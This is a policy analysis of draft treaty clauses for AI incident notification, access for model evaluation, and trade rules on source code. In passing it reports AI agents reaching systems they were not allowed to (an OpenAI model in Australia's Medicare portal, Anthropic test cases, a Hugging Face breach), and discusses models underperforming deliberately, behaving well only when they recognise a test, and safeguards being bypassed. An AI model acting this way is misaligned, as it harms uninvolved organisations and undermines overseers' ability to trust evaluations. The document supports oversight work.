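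An incident clause could also require a state that suffers an AI incident to notify the developer's home state. The International Civil Aviation Organization has a similar rule for aircraft. A state where a foreign aircraft has an accident must notify, among others, the states where the aircraft is registered and where it was designed and built. Such a clause would help when the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did, and the developer does not yet know that its system is responsible.

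A bilateral channel leaves out other countries. If an American system damages an Australian network, a US-China agreement gives Australia no right to be told. The two governments could agree to pass on warnings that concern third countries, but they have not said they will.

### A first alert, then a report

Setting a reporting deadline means trading speed against accuracy. On the first day of an incident, officials may know that something is wrong but not why, and they may later retract much of what they first believed. If a clause requires a complete account within 24 hours, they will either guess or miss the deadline, but if it allows a month, the recipient loses time to limit the damage.

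The usual solution is to ask for a little information quickly and the rest later. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. An AI clause could follow this pattern and, like the nuclear convention, leave the suspected cause for the follow-up. It should also let parties correct an alert later without penalty. Otherwise, lawyers would delay the alert by reviewing every word before officials could send it.

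A government that warns a rival on the first day does so before it knows how embarrassing the full story will be. Some governments will therefore want a longer deadline for the first alert, but delay reduces the value of the alert more than that of the full report. If drafters have to compromise, they should preferably extend the deadline for the report.

### The Medicare portal

When a deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI learned of the access in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

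The table shows the last day for notice under three common deadlines if a clause had covered the incident and required notice to Australia. It gives the earliest and latest possible dates because the incident is known only to have been discovered in August.

| Deadline | Counted from the access on 18 June | From discovery, if on 1 August | From discovery, if on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 19 June | 2 August | 1 September |
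| 72 hours | 21 June | 4 August | 3 September |
| 15 days | 3 July | 16 August | 15 September |

If time ran from the event, all three deadlines would have expired before OpenAI knew about it, and the US would have been in breach through no decision of its own. If time ran from discovery, notice on 10 September would have been too late under the 24-hour and 72-hour rules, whichever day in August OpenAI discovered the access. Under the 15-day rule, it would have been on time only if the discovery came on or after 26 August. The same facts could therefore show a delay of more than two months or no breach.

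Counting from discovery is fairer, but a company that checks its logs carefully then faces a deadline sooner than a careless one, which can remain unaware of an incident for months. In this case most of the delay, between 44 and 74 days, came before discovery, and no reporting deadline would have shortened it. Australia would have gained more from a rule requiring developers to review their agents' actions within, say, a week of each test.

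A clause can reduce a developer's incentive to stay ignorant of incidents by starting the reporting period when the developer knew or should have known of one, though the parties may then argue about what it should have known. The clause could also require every notice to give the dates of the event and its discovery. Other governments could then see long gaps between the two, even if the gaps broke no rule.

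Drafters also have to decide whose discovery counts. Under the specimen clause only the state's does, so the developer's own reporting period comes first. With fifteen days for OpenAI and then 72 hours for the US government, Australia would have had to hear by 19 August if OpenAI found out on 1 August. But if OpenAI found out on 31 August, the deadline would have been 18 September, eight days later than Australia actually heard. A chain of deadlines can thus be slower than a telephone call from the company. The clause should at least leave developers free to warn a victim directly, and it could treat the developer's discovery as the start of both deadlines:

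> A Party shall send a first alert within [24] [72] hours after its competent authority, or a developer under its jurisdiction, has reasonable grounds to suspect a notifiable incident. It shall send a full report within [15] days of the alert. Both the alert and the report shall give the dates on which the incident began and the developer first suspected it.

The words "or a developer under its jurisdiction" would make the state responsible when a company fails to report an incident. That gives the government a strong reason to pass a reporting law with a short deadline, but any government without such a law will find the sentence hard to accept. The fallback is to count the time from when the authority itself learns of the incident, and to require domestic reporting separately.

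Twenty-four hours seems a reasonable deadline for reporting an intrusion that may still be under way, because the harm can grow by the hour and the recipient needs only to know where to look. Allowing 72 hours would do little harm for an old incident that has clearly ended. Fifteen days suits a full report but is too long for a first alert, unless the parties want the notices mainly for learning rather than protection.

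### Limits on onward use

The nuclear convention's default of openness suits radiation accidents, because people downwind need the facts and can't use them to cause another accident. A notice about an AI incident, however, may describe a method of attack that still works. The specimen clause therefore reverses that default and requires the sender's written consent before the recipient's government passes a notice to anyone outside it.

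This rule would sometimes defeat its own purpose if applied strictly. The Medicare service belongs to the government, but many hospitals, banks and power companies are private. A ministry that learned of a threat to a private hospital would have to wait for foreign consent before warning the hospital. A better rule would let the recipient pass on whatever a potential victim needs to protect itself, while withholding the details of the attack and, where possible, the developer's name.

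Officials also need to know quickly which parts of a notice they may share. Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share a message. An AI notice could carry a similar label on each paragraph, with a default for unlabelled text. Drafters should also cover requests under freedom-of-information laws, because a promise of confidentiality offers little protection if a journalist or competitor can obtain the notice from the recipient.

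Secret use is much harder to prevent. An intelligence service that reads about a weakness in a rival's model can exploit it without copying the document to anyone, and the sender could probably never prove where the idea came from. Neither a colour label nor the word "shall" prevents this, so the practical protection between rivals is to leave out what the recipient does not need. Australia, for example, needed the time of the access and the pages involved, but not an account of how OpenAI trained the model. Chan similarly suggests in EconoTimes that US-China cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details.

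### Separating reports from blame

A company's lawyers may advise against reporting an incident promptly because the report could become evidence in court, and a government may fear that a notice will read as a confession. Aviation has long tried to remove this fear. Its international rules state that accident investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. They also restrict the use of some records for other purposes, although a competent authority can still order disclosure for good reason. Under the American scheme for confidential safety reports, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

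A treaty clause could offer protection at several levels, and drafters should specify which they mean. Under the mildest, sending a notice is not an admission that the state has broken international law. Governments should find this easy to accept because it concedes almost nothing, as a state is not normally responsible for everything a private company does.

A stronger version stops the recipient from using the notice as evidence against the developer:

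> A notice under this Article is not an admission of responsibility. The receiving Party shall not use it, or allow its use, as evidence in proceedings against the person who reported the incident. This does not prevent proceedings based on evidence obtained independently.

The last sentence protects the report but not the conduct it describes. If the model in the Medicare case had reached patients' records, Australian regulators could still have investigated the breach using the service's own logs, and patients could still have sued. The protection is incomplete, though, because investigators would learn from the notice which logs to read, so a developer would still have some reason to hesitate to report.

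Full immunity for anyone who reports would remove that hesitation but create a worse problem, because a company could release an agent it knew to be unsafe, wait for the damage and then escape liability by reporting it, leaving victims to bear the losses. Governments are unlikely to accept this for serious harm, and the American aviation scheme does not grant full immunity either. Governments might accept a limited version for near misses, in which a developer that reports promptly and has not been reckless avoids regulatory fines. Near misses hurt nobody, and other governments are least likely to discover them on their own.

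## Evaluation access clauses: who may test a model and how deeply

A government that relies on incident notices learns of a danger only after an incident. An outside tester may find the danger earlier but needs more access to the model than an ordinary user has, and anything the tester sees could leak. The developer and its home state want to show as little as possible, while a foreign government wants enough access to trust the test results.

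### Five levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three groups. With black-box access, a tester can only ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings and the ability to train it further. White-box access gives full access to the system. The table divides the black-box group into three levels because a government might accept one level and refuse the next.

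| Level | What the tester can learn | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the product behaves and whether simple attempts at misuse succeed | Little, unless the model is still secret |
| Queries with safeguards off | What the model can do when nothing makes it refuse | Dangerous answers, and the use of a version that would help an attacker |
| Reasoning records | Whether a poor result reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance | Working that competitors could use to train their own models |
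| Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's data) | Which abilities a determined user could bring out | The data and methods that brought them out |
| Weights | Hidden abilities and behaviour that questions miss | The model itself, if somebody copies the weights |

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. A tester who leaves both in place measures the model and its safeguards together. If the model doesn't explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it is unable to or the safeguards prevented it. The difference matters because safeguards can fail. Scher and colleagues note that people can fairly easily write inputs that bypass them, and anyone who steals the model can run it without the filters. The EU's code of practice, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, therefore says that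 evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute counted nineteen unsanctioned actions in testing in 2026, but the count can't show how many of them the safeguards would have stopped. To measure this, a clause could require testers to run the same tasks with safeguards on and off and report both results.

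Reasoning records, the steps that many models write out before they answer, can help testers detect when a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The records are useful only if they reflect what produces the answer, and testers can't assume that they do.

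Grey-box access makes rare failures easier to measure. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some grey-box interfaces show how likely the model is to choose each next word or part of a word. The tester can then write out a dangerous answer and multiply the chances of its successive parts to find how likely the model is to produce it. The true chance of the model giving that information is at least this high, since it could use other words. The drawback for the developer is that a skilled tester can also use these figures to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

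White-box methods can reveal dangerous behaviour that questioning misses. The developer doesn't always have to hand over the weights, because the tester can work through a controlled interface on the developer's computers or visit in person. A clause that grants "access to weights" should therefore specify whether the tester may inspect them or keep a copy. Sealed computing environments may eventually let a tester analyse a model without seeing the sensitive parts, but Charnock and colleagues think these environments need to become more efficient and easier to use before developers can rely on them at scale.

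The access a test needs also depends on the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a larger jump or when the decision to release depends on the result. This scale is sensible, but somebody has to judge the size of the jump before the test, when the developer knows far more than anyone else. It would be safer to let the tester start with modest access and ask for more when the first results leave a specific question open.

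Too little time can limit a test as much as shallow access. The British institute and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while under the EU code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer test, however, the developer may change the model and release a version the tester never saw.

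The study classifies methods of access but does not measure how many more dangers testers find at each level, so negotiators can't use it to estimate how much safety an extra level would add. Its argument that developers can manage the security risks depends on measures such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised visits. These measures work reasonably well against a contractor whom the developer can sue, but they offer much less protection against a rival government whose testers may share what they learn with its intelligence service.

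### Three ways to arrange a test across borders

A foreign tester can ask the developer for permission, as the UK does, or use a legal power over companies that sell in its market, as the EU can. It can also act for an international body, as in Article XIII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| | UK institute | European Commission | Draft treaty's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
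| Who decides on a test | The developer, by agreeing to it | The AI Office, after consulting the EU's AI Board | The agency |
| Greatest depth | Whatever the developer grants | Weights, source code and anything employees can use | Not specified; the agency chooses the methods |
| Who receives results | Depends on the agreement | The Commission | The agency, which may give parties a summary |
| Penalty for refusal | None | A fine | None in the article itself |

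Voluntary testing can start quickly, because nobody has to pass a law. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company reports working with the British and American institutes and giving outside assessors early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. Voluntary access can also go fairly deep. Participating developers let METR, an American non-profit, test their most capable internal models and read the unedited reasoning records for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

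The developer can still refuse, choose which model is tested, or allow only a few days. The participants in METR's exercise also decided which non-public information METR could publish. The British institute has no right to test a company's next model, so it is in a weak position if the company dislikes its findings. A treaty could fix this without giving Britain power over American companies, by making the US responsible for ensuring that they grant access. The US would then need the power to make them do so.

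The EU already has an evaluation access clause. Its powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out how the Commission can use them. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model and the same access as the company's employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the Commission's activity, since a developer who saw the test questions could train the next version to pass them. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

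However, the Commission can't routinely test every model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may test a model only to check compliance when other information has proved insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, some of them about independent evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so it may depend less on developers' computers in future.

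It is unclear how early in a model's life these powers apply. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless the model escapes and affects the EU market. The powers may cover a finished model awaiting release but not one still in training. Treaty drafters should specify the stage at which they begin to apply.

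The draft treaty would let the proposed International Superintelligence Agency require tests of any model produced by declared training within the treaty's limits. Agency officials would run the tests at the agency's sites or on monitored groups of chips, so a developer might not have to move its weights. The tests would mainly help the agency decide whether the treaty's limits need to change. Parties would not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner granted it.

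This protects secrets better than sending one government's testers into another's laboratories. But a small state would have to trust a summary that the agency is not required to provide. The agency's director-general could share details with parties or the public if this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction". That gives one official a great deal of discretion, and the US and China would probably want a say in how the director-general used it.

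### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators could watch a model's training and question the people responsible, which a tester who is given only the finished model can't do. Governments that sign a treaty could use these evaluators instead of creating an inspectorate, if the evaluators are independent enough.

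The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Under its conditions, companies should not own or govern the evaluators, give them other significant business or make payment depend on their findings. Evaluators should control what they write and disclose how much access they had. The letter also asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

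Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, does not meet all of these conditions. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A foreign government would have good reason to doubt a favourable report from Accenture, though the firm may still do careful work. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

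OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

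A treaty could usefully copy the right to explain what is missing. If a tester reports that it found no danger but could not examine the training data, another government knows how much weight to give the report. The limit on employees' statements is more worrying, because employees may be the only people who know where to look. OpenAI also dismissed three employees in the weeks after the pledge. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell a tester less. A clause could protect employees who answer an approved tester's questions truthfully.

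Money is a problem for public testers too. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Not all of this will pay for evaluation, but each company's yearly average is more than twice the British institute's annual budget and over thirteen times that of its American counterpart, CAISI. Lee and Hedlin doubt that any US government body would have enough computing power to run its own tests. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and complained that the office's hiring rules made it hard to compete for them. If a treaty gave ninety governments the right to test models, only the few that could afford testing would be able to use it.

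### When the test itself causes the incident

Testers have to give a model difficult and sometimes dangerous tasks, so a badly contained test can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three cases began in such tests. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic's models were working in supposedly secure environments that configuration mistakes had left connected to the internet. Three cases in more than 140,000 test runs is a low rate, but each involved the systems of an organisation that had not agreed to take part.

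Outside testers can make such mistakes too. Punto Informatico reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, included independent evaluation organisations among those whose AI agents had caused incidents. If a treaty increases the number of testers, there will be more places where containment can fail.

A clause should therefore require the tester to check before each run that the model can reach only approved systems, to have someone watching who can stop the run, and to warn anyone whose systems the model may have entered. A second person should repeat the check, since whoever made a configuration mistake is likely to overlook it again. These requirements should also cover developers' own tests, where the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three cases arose.

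Containment can conflict with the secrecy of the test. If the developer switches off its logs to avoid seeing the questions, it may not notice when the model leaves the test environment. The parties can instead have the tester keep the full record while the developer monitors only whether the model connects to anything outside. If the model escapes, both would have to give their records to investigators.

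The clause also has to say who pays for damage caused by a test. Suppose a British government tester runs an American model in London and the model damages a hospital's computers in Australia. The hospital would struggle to prove who was careless, and might find it hard to sue a foreign government. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects handles a similar problem by making the launching state pay for damage on the ground even if nobody proves fault. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

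If an AI test causes harm, the fairest starting point is probably for the state that appointed the tester to compensate the victim, because its tester controls the test environment. That state could then recover the money from a developer that had concealed a known danger. Governments facing unlimited claims might test less, so they may want a cap or compulsory insurance, but a low cap would leave the victim with some of the cost.

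### A specimen clause and its choices

> **This specimen is for illustration only. No government has proposed or adopted it.**
>
> **Article Y: Access for evaluation**
>
> 1. Each Party shall ensure that developers under its jurisdiction give an approved tester access to every model covered by Annex C [before its first internal use] [at least 20 working days before its release] [within 30 days of a reasoned request].
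>
> 2. The tester shall be [the other Party's institute] [an independent organisation that both Parties accept] [the Secretariat].
>
> 3. Access shall include [ordinary queries] [queries with safeguards off, and reasoning records] [fine-tuning] [inspection of the weights]. The tester may request deeper access by explaining in writing which question it cannot otherwise answer.
>
> 4. The tester shall work [on the developer's systems] [at its own premises] [at a secure site that both Parties accept]. It shall not copy the weights without the developer's consent. The developer shall not record or study the tests without the tester's consent.
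>
> 5. The tester shall report its findings, and any limits on its access, to [the developer's home Party] [both Parties] [all Parties]. Parties may use the report only to [reduce risks] [reduce risks and decide whether to allow the model on their markets].
>
> 6. The tester shall prevent the model from reaching systems outside the test. If the model reaches one, the tester shall stop the test and immediately warn anyone who may be affected.
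>
> 7. The Party that appointed the tester shall compensate third parties for damage from the test. It may recover this cost from a developer that concealed a relevant danger.

The timing in paragraph 1 determines which dangers the tester can find early enough to act on. A test before release protects the public but comes too late for an agent that escapes during internal use. A test before internal use could catch that, though the developer would have to interrupt its work and the model might change a great deal afterwards. Testing on request is the least burdensome option, but the requesting government has to know that the model exists. An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded it, so a test after release comes too late. Lee and Hedlin describe an emerging Chinese framework, from the developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia, that would delay full publication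 of models in its middle category while experts assess the weights.

The choice of tester in paragraph 2 depends mostly on trust. Each government trusts its own institute most and its rival's least. An independent organisation may suit both, but then they must agree on who pays it. Lee and Hedlin want an industry body or a government agency to select and pay auditors, so that the companies under examination do not. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test models before release. Such a body would have money and expertise, but foreign governments might see it as the companies testing themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a useful compromise on individual testers by letting a state reject an inspector in advance, but not once it has received notice of the inspection.

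The second option in paragraph 3, queries with safeguards off, is probably the minimum depth of access that makes a treaty worthwhile. Any government can already send ordinary queries to a model on sale, so a right to do so adds little except before release. A government that queried the model with safeguards off would learn what a thief or a determined attacker could do with it. Rivals are unlikely to agree to inspection of the weights at first, and allies may want to reserve it for the most capable models. Paragraph 3 omits source code because some trade agreements forbid governments to demand it.

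Where testing takes place under paragraph 4 determines who has to trust whom. If the tester works on the developer's systems, the weights stay where they are, but the tester has to trust the developer to provide the right model and not to watch the tests. Testing at the tester's own premises requires the developer to send the weights, which a spy or careless employee could copy. A shared secure site reduces both problems, but someone has to build it and the parties have to agree on who guards it. For a first agreement, working on the developer's systems is easier to accept, especially if the tester can later check that the released model is the one it tested.

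Paragraph 5 involves a trade-off between giving tests real consequences and encouraging developers to be open. If a government can use a bad result to keep a model off its market, the developer has a strong reason to give no more access than the clause requires. If governments can use results only to reduce risks, developers may be more open, as they have been with the British institute, but a government that received alarming results would have to rely on the developer to act on them. The middle course is to let a government restrict a model only after giving the developer a short period to fix the problem. Whatever they choose, drafters should keep the duty to report limits on access, for the reason given in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

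### Accepting another country's results

Few governments can afford a serious testing institute, and developers don't want to repeat the same test for each government. Under mutual recognition, one state would accept the results of another's tests. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have done something similar for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory follows the agreed test methods and standards of good practice, other members must accept its data without repeating the test. Each government still decides whether the chemical is safe enough to sell.

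AI testing does not yet have the common standards that make this possible. The EU's AI Office has been consulting experts on the independence and qualifications external evaluators should have, according to the European Commission. A developer can also alter a model between the British test and its French release, whereas a chemical stays the same.

If governments automatically recognised each other's test results, one that expects 20 business days of testing would have had to accept a result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from testers who had less than a week. Developers could then take their models to whichever country has the least demanding tests. Recognition should therefore depend on the version tested, the level of access and the time available, and it should lapse when the developer changes the model significantly.

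It would also make sense to treat good and bad results differently. If a tester shows that a model can carry out a cyberattack, another institute can examine the record and usually repeat the test. If the tester finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the tester may not have looked hard enough. A clause could reflect this:

> A Party shall take account of another Party's finding that a model has a dangerous ability. It shall accept a finding that a model lacks such an ability only if the tester examined the version in use and had at least [the second] [the third] level of access in Article Y and at least [20] working days. A Party may test the model again if it has reason to doubt the finding.

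The last sentence matters because even close partners sometimes need to check each other's work. European regulators had long relied heavily on American certification of Boeing aircraft. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the European regulator carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. The agreement between the two regulators survived, but Europe needed enough expertise of its own to question the American findings. A country that stopped testing entirely because it could rely on others would lose that ability.

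Recognition is most realistic between countries whose institutes have already tested the same model separately and compared their results. The US and China are far from this. Each could still take the other's warnings seriously without accepting its assurances, and a warning that proved correct would be a reason to trust the next one.

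## Trade rules that forbid demands for source code

The specimen evaluation clause leaves out source code (the human-readable instructions that programmers write for a computer) because many governments have promised in trade agreements not to demand it. Such a government could break its promise by requiring a foreign AI company to show its code to testers. It is less clear whether the promise also covers demands for a model's weights or for the right to ask the model questions.

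### What the clause forbids

The source-code clause is a response to forced technology transfer, in which a government makes foreign companies hand over technology to do business there. Companies feared that officials would obtain code through product approvals and pass it to local competitors, and their complaints were often about China. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, points out that the EU, Japan, the UK and the US put the clause into agreements with each other although nobody accuses them of forcing technology transfer. They see the clause as a standard worth spreading before they negotiate with other countries.

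Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership is an early and influential version of this rule. Eleven countries kept it in a 2018 successor agreement after the US withdrew. Under this rule, a government may not make people or companies from other member countries hand over or reveal their software's source code before anyone can import, distribute, sell or use the software on its territory. The article covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. It allows a government to order a company to change its code to comply with the law, but has no exception that lets a regulator read the code first.

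The clause protects only foreign owners, which makes it easier to draft an evaluation agreement that complies with it. Under the specimen Article Y, each state obtains access from developers under its own jurisdiction. If the US orders an American company to admit British testers, the clause does not apply because the code's owner is not foreign. A conflict with the clause arises when a government uses its power over foreign companies that sell in its market, as the EU does. One could also arise when a local laboratory has a foreign parent, as Google DeepMind in London does.

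### How the exceptions have widened

Later agreements give regulators more access (treaty texts in Irion and in Jones, Collins and colleagues, *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, 2024).

| Agreement | What it protects | When a regulator may require access |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific (2018) | Source code of mass-market software | No specific exception |
| US-Mexico-Canada (2018) | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | For a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" |
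| EU-UK (2020) | Source code, even if access is not a condition of sale | To protect the public safety of users online |
| UK-Ukraine (2023) | Source code and algorithms embedded in it, but not written descriptions of them | For an investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement; designated assessment bodies may also ask |
| EU-Singapore (2026) | Source code | For similar purposes, before or after sale |
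| EU-India (text published in 2026) | Source code, including code inside products | For investigations, inspections, examinations and enforcement |

The EU-Singapore agreement is the most useful precedent for AI testing. It entered into force on 1 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026). *Agreement on digital trade* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lets authorities require source code before or after its sale or use, to enforce laws that pursue a legitimate public policy. It gives "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as an example. Private assessors can also use this exception if a government has delegated powers to them. Both authorities and assessors must protect the code against unauthorised disclosure.

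Kushe (2026) argues in *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* that the agreement leaves less room for AI governance than India's agreement with the UK. The UK agreement has a footnote expressly recognising "algorithmic accountability" and another that leaves documentation about an algorithm unprotected. The EU agreement has neither, but it provides for a review after five years, when India could ask for them.

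Some governments have stopped pursuing the clause. The US withdrew its support in October 2023, saying that it needed room to regulate technology. New Zealand stopped negotiating such clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the Trans-Pacific version did not adequately address concerns about biased algorithms. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025) notes that the settled text from the World Trade Organization's electronic commerce talks has no binding source-code clause either.

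### The US agreements of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has brought the clause back. At least three of the administration's ten new reciprocal trade agreements, those with Malaysia, Taiwan and Jordan, contain a version, according to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide from the American technology industry association CCIA. CCIA regards all ten agreements as binding, but each takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures and notify each other.

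The three bans cover much more than source code. Malaysia, for example, may not make US companies provide access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. Model weights would almost certainly count as proprietary knowledge. But the exception for regulators mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it, and only for a specific investigation or similar proceeding. Read literally, it means a Malaysian regulator investigating a dangerous American model could demand the code but not the weights. The negotiators may not have intended this, since the exception closely follows the US-Mexico-Canada text, whose ban covers only code and algorithms.

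The US also does not promise Malaysia, Taiwan or Jordan the same treatment in return, although the Taiwan text affirms that the US currently has no such measures.

Other promises in these agreements could affect testing. All ten partners agree not to discriminate against US digital services. If a country tested only models above a high computing threshold, and only American companies reached it, the US could complain of discrimination even though the rule named no nationality. Malaysia must accept American conformity assessment for US goods without adding its own. That could apply to a medical device containing an AI model, but less clearly to a model that people use online.

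### Whether weights and queries are source code

Irion found no definition of source code in the agreements she compared. Under the Vienna Convention, a tribunal would start from the term's ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The table gives the most likely result for each kind of access, but no tribunal appears to have ruled on the question.

| What the tester wants | Under a ban on demanding source code | Under the broader US wording |
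|---|---|---|
| Queries, with or without safeguards | Probably allowed | Uncertain; could be access to "technology" |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Probably allowed | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Inspection of weights | Uncertain, but probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Training code | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Forbidden unless an exception applies |

Training code is clearly source code, because programmers write it in an ordinary programming language. Weights are not human-readable instructions, so they would fall outside Mahusin and Prilliadi's definition of source code. Jones and colleagues are less sure. They report that computer scientists have no settled definition and often use "code" for machine learning models, so a tribunal might reasonably include algorithms and even training data. The purpose of the clause also supports a broad reading, since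 weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

EU practice, by contrast, suggests that weights are not source code. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, reports that the draft rules for enforcing the AI Act listed source code and weights separately, which would be odd if weights were source code. However, one party's domestic rules do not prove what both parties meant in a treaty. Weights probably fall outside the older clauses, but a drafter should not rely on this.

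Irion goes further and argues that the clause covers the interfaces through which people send questions to a model, because programmers write those interfaces in source code. This reading would threaten even the shallowest testing, but it seems too broad. A tester can send a question and get an answer without seeing the interface's code, just as people use websites without reading the code behind them. Her argument is stronger if a government makes a company build a new interface for testers, though several agreements expressly allow governments to require changes to code.

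### Routine testing before release

If a test requires source code, the government needs an exception that covers the demand. Exceptions are hardest to apply to a law that requires tests of every powerful model before release, even when the developer is not suspected of wrongdoing.

Irion reads the American exception for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination" as covering individual cases, mostly after a product is in use. On this reading, a general duty to submit models for testing falls outside the exception. A government could answer that officials often inspect without suspicion, as when they visit a restaurant nobody has complained about, and that a test of one named model is specific even if a general law requires it. Both readings are possible, but Irion's is probably stronger because the word "specific" has to exclude something, and routine tests are the most obvious candidate.

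Kushe makes a similar criticism of the EU-India text. She thinks its exceptions apply only once a case or investigation is under way, so that regulators can look "under the hood after the smoke is visible". But she also says the exceptions cover inspections and examinations as well as investigations, which leaves more room for routine tests than she suggests. The EU-Singapore text avoids this dispute because it expressly covers access before sale.

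Who does the testing can matter as much as when it happens. The American exception is for a "regulatory body or judicial authority". The UK's AI Security Institute and METR are not regulators, so neither clearly qualifies. Jones and colleagues would solve this with an exception that covers assessments carried out by a regulator or on its behalf.

A government whose measure fits no specific exception can still turn to the general ones, which cover aims such as public order and the protection of life, but it must then prove that the measure was necessary. *Digital Trade Agreements* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2025), a paper for the campaign group European Digital Rights, cites a review in which only two of 48 attempts to use such exceptions in world trade disputes succeeded. None of those attempts is known to have concerned a source-code clause, and countries seldom challenge a measure that plainly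 qualifies. The figure therefore probably makes the exceptions look weaker than they are, but they are still a poor basis for planning a testing programme.

Security exceptions are usually easier to use, according to Irion. They might cover a test of whether a model can help build a weapon or attack a power grid, but would be harder to apply to a test for bias in lending.

### The clause and the EU's AI Act

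More broadly, Irion objects that the clause restricts AI oversight even if nobody brings a dispute, because officials write weaker laws to avoid conflicting with it. The University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021) summarises an earlier study in which she warned that the clause would limit the EU's ability to regulate AI in consumers' interests. She later used a freedom of information request to obtain internal documents from the European Commission, as Euractiv reported in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*.

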